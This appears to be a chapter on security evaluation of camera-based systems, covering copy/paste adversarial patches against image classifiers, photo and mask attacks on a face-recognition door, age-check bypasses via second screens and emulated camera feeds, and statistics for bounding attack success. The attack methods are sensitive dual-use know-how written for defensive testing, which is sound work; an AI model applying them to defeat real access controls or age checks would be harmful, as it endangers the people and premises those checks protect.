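Some attacks are easy to carry out but hard to think of. In a copy and paste attack, someone pastes a picture of one ordinary thing into a picture of another, and the classifier labels the result as a third thing. In the physical version, someone places a real object in the camera's view.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found several by mapping what a classifier had learned. They ran a million photographs through it and recorded how strongly the units in one layer responded at one random spot in each photograph. They arranged these records so that similar ones were close together, divided the arrangement into a grid and averaged the records in each cell. They then used an optimiser to generate a picture that would produce each average response. The resulting map of small pictures shows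 fur in one area and text in another.

The team compared the parts of the map that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". One picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for red stitches and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the photograph "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed the label to "baseball".

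Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, changed the network's answer to the intended category about 40% of the time. Choosing the best corner and patch size for each photograph raised this to about 50%. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, on pictures from its own training set, and point out that computed patches work much more reliably.

Casper and colleagues used gradients more directly. They optimised a patch through an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, so that it would contain recognisable shapes instead of noise. One patch that made the classifier label bees as flies was full of coloured circles. The circles reminded the researchers of a traffic light, so they pasted one beside a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

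A person had to notice the resemblance. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated that step:

1. Compute ten patches with gradients for a chosen mistake, such as envelope to carton.
2. Record how the network's second-to-last layer responds to them, and to each of 265,457 candidate images, nearly all of them natural.
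3. Keep the 300 images whose responses are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target category.
4. Paste these into 50 pictures and keep the ten that work best.

The search covered 5,000 pairs of categories that the classifier already tended to confuse. It found, for example, that pictures of cats can make the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and that pictures of young children can make it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Of the 50,000 images selected, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time. For fragments cut from pictures of the target category, the figure was 10.4%, so showing the classifier the thing you want it to see is hard to beat. In the entrance example, that would mean showing it a photograph of an employee.

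Attacks between unrelated categories were much harder. When the team tried to make the classifier label pictures of clothing as traffic objects, only one of 1,000 selected images worked at least half the time, although 54% worked on at least one picture.

These searches need full access to the model, which an untrained attacker doesn't have. They still belong in a test for untrained attackers, because the threat model limits what the attacker can do, not how the evaluator looks for weaknesses. The evaluator only has to make sure that the final object is one the attacker could own, such as a baseball, and show to the camera without running a search.

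An evaluator may find such an object by searching even if nobody would come across it by chance. To estimate how likely people are to come across one, the evaluator can also test a random sample of household objects. If one in 50 works, the public will probably find one soon. If the search finds only one among a quarter of a million and the random sample contains none, the risk is lower, at least until somebody publishes the trick.

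For the entrance, the evaluator could compute patterns that make a public face recogniser match a stranger to an employee, then search a shop's catalogue for scarves, hats and glasses that produce similar responses. The evaluator would then test the best candidates on the real camera. They might all fail, because the published searches attacked classifiers of everyday objects, and getting a stranger matched to one particular employee may be as hard as getting clothing classified as a lorry.

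### Accidents that look like attacks

Carmakers deal with accidental problems, such as a muddy or fallen sign or a shirt with a speed limit printed on it, under the safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because engineers specified a function badly or it doesn't perform well enough.

Engineers who follow the ISO standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a dirty sign, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They sort scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The standard has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Engineers also set criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict when it operates or hand control to the driver.

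ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. An earlier version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), counted intentional alteration of a system's operation among these excluded acts and called it "feature abuse". Mud over a digit on a sign therefore falls to the safety team, and black paint over the same digit probably falls to the security team, even if the camera image is the same. Each team could assume that the other has tested covered digits, but one set of tests would serve both.

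The teams do need different estimates of how often the failure will happen. For accidents, the failure rate is an average over the conditions that occur:

accidental rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition).

An attacker can choose the condition, so the relevant figure is the largest P(failure | condition) among those he can create.

Suppose that 90% of dirty signs have a thin film that never causes a misreading, 9% have splashes that cause a misreading 2% of the time, and 1% have a stripe across the digit that causes a misreading 60% of the time. A car would then misread about 0.8% of dirty signs (0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60). Somebody with a brush who knows about the stripe can cause a misreading 60% of the time, and can also choose the junction and the hour.

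Intent also changes what happens after a repair. If engineers fix the stripe, accidental misreadings fall and stay down, but an attacker looks for another pattern.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the company with the side entrance can borrow the method. The company's triggering conditions would include condensation on the lens, low sun, a staff magazine with an employee's face on the cover, and relatives who look like employees. An employee's brother who visits once a year might open the door by accident. If a thief hears about it, he could pay the brother to come back every night.

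### Testing the entrance

The evaluator should test the installed camera at the door, by day and by night, with the liveness check and the lockout switched on, and record whether the door opens.

Testing the face recogniser and the liveness check separately could miss a fault in how the software combines them, a kind of fault that Evtimov and colleagues often found in deployed systems. If a visitor holds a photograph of an authorised person beside his own face, the liveness check might examine the visitor while the recogniser examines the photograph. The door would then open even though each model's output was correct for the face it examined.

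In iBeta's *250725 Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025), the testers alternated one genuine attempt with three attacks until each type of attack object had 150 attack attempts and 50 genuine ones, or until eight hours had passed. Alternating lets testers check that the camera still accepts real people.

The letter counts both "Fake" and "Undecided" as failures for the attacker. At the entrance, an undecided result might trigger a call to a remote guard who opens the door to be helpful, so the test has to continue until the attacker gets inside or gives up.

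iBeta's volunteers were also cooperative. As Biometric Update's *Suprema's BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD Level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta* explains, they willingly pose for photographs, record videos or sit for a cast of the face. The fraudster at the entrance has to manage with pictures taken from a distance or found online, so a laboratory mask may be better than his. On the other hand, he has two weeks to practise.

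Lavermicocca and colleagues first completed each age check honestly to confirm that it worked, then counted an attack as successful if it got through within three attempts. Ten of the 15 providers they identified offered age estimation from a selfie. Showing the camera a picture on a second screen got past five of the ten, while supplying a false camera feed from an emulated phone got past nine. No provider stopped every attack, though one stopped all those from a screen or an emulated phone and accepted some from a modified real phone. For the entrance, this means testing the cable between the camera and the door as well as the lens, if an intruder could reach the cable.

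### No successes in 150 attempts

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

If an attack fails in all 150 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 3 / 150, or 2%. The attack may never work, but the test can't rule out that it works one time in 50.

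An intruder who makes five attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If he makes five attempts a night for ten nights, the probability rises to about 64%. To keep the chance in one visit below 5%, the company would have to show that a single attempt succeeds no more than about 1% of the time, which takes 293 test attempts without a success.

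iBeta's *251230 Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 150 attacks with each of five types of object against a face scanner, with no successes in 750. Dividing 3 by 750 gives 0.4%, but that bound applies only to the average of the five types. For the best of them, the bound is 2%, since each failed 150 times.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers present ten masks 15 times each, and each mask either always works or never does, they have only ten independent trials and a bound of about 26%. The effective number of trials is usually between 10 and 150, so making more masks is better than presenting the same ones more often.

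If a few attacks succeed in the test, the upper bound on the success rate rises quickly. Three successes in 150 attempts is a rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 5%.

These figures apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The calculation assumes that the test attempts are a sample of what the attacker will do, so 150 attempts with printed photographs don't show how often a mask would succeed. An attacker who learns that photographs fail will switch to another method.

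For this reason, searching for weaknesses requires a different plan from measuring them. Suppose the panel has produced 50 ideas and the evaluator has 150 attempts. Using them all on one idea would measure it well but leave the other 49 untested. If the evaluator tries each idea three times instead, an idea that works half the time has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator can then test each of the most promising ideas with 150 new attempts and, as with practice drives, leave the earlier attempts out of the count.

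### Writing the claim

For the visitor and the fraudster at the entrance, the company could write: "With the software installed in November 2026, no stranger opened the side door in 150 attempts with each of six types of photograph and mask. At 95% confidence, each type succeeds in no more than 2% of attempts." It should also report the lighting, the number of different objects and people, the attempts by genuine employees, and the routes it didn't test, such as following somebody in. A new software version, a moved camera or a newly published attack would be a reason to repeat the test.

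Tests with expert attackers support a different kind of claim. If one expert computes a pattern and it fails 150 times, the company can bound that pattern's success rate but learns very little about the next expert's pattern. Even if three independent experts each spent three months and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would succeed is 63%. Few companies can afford enough experts to lower that bound. It is more honest to report what the experts knew, how long they worked, what they tried and how close they came, without a percentage.
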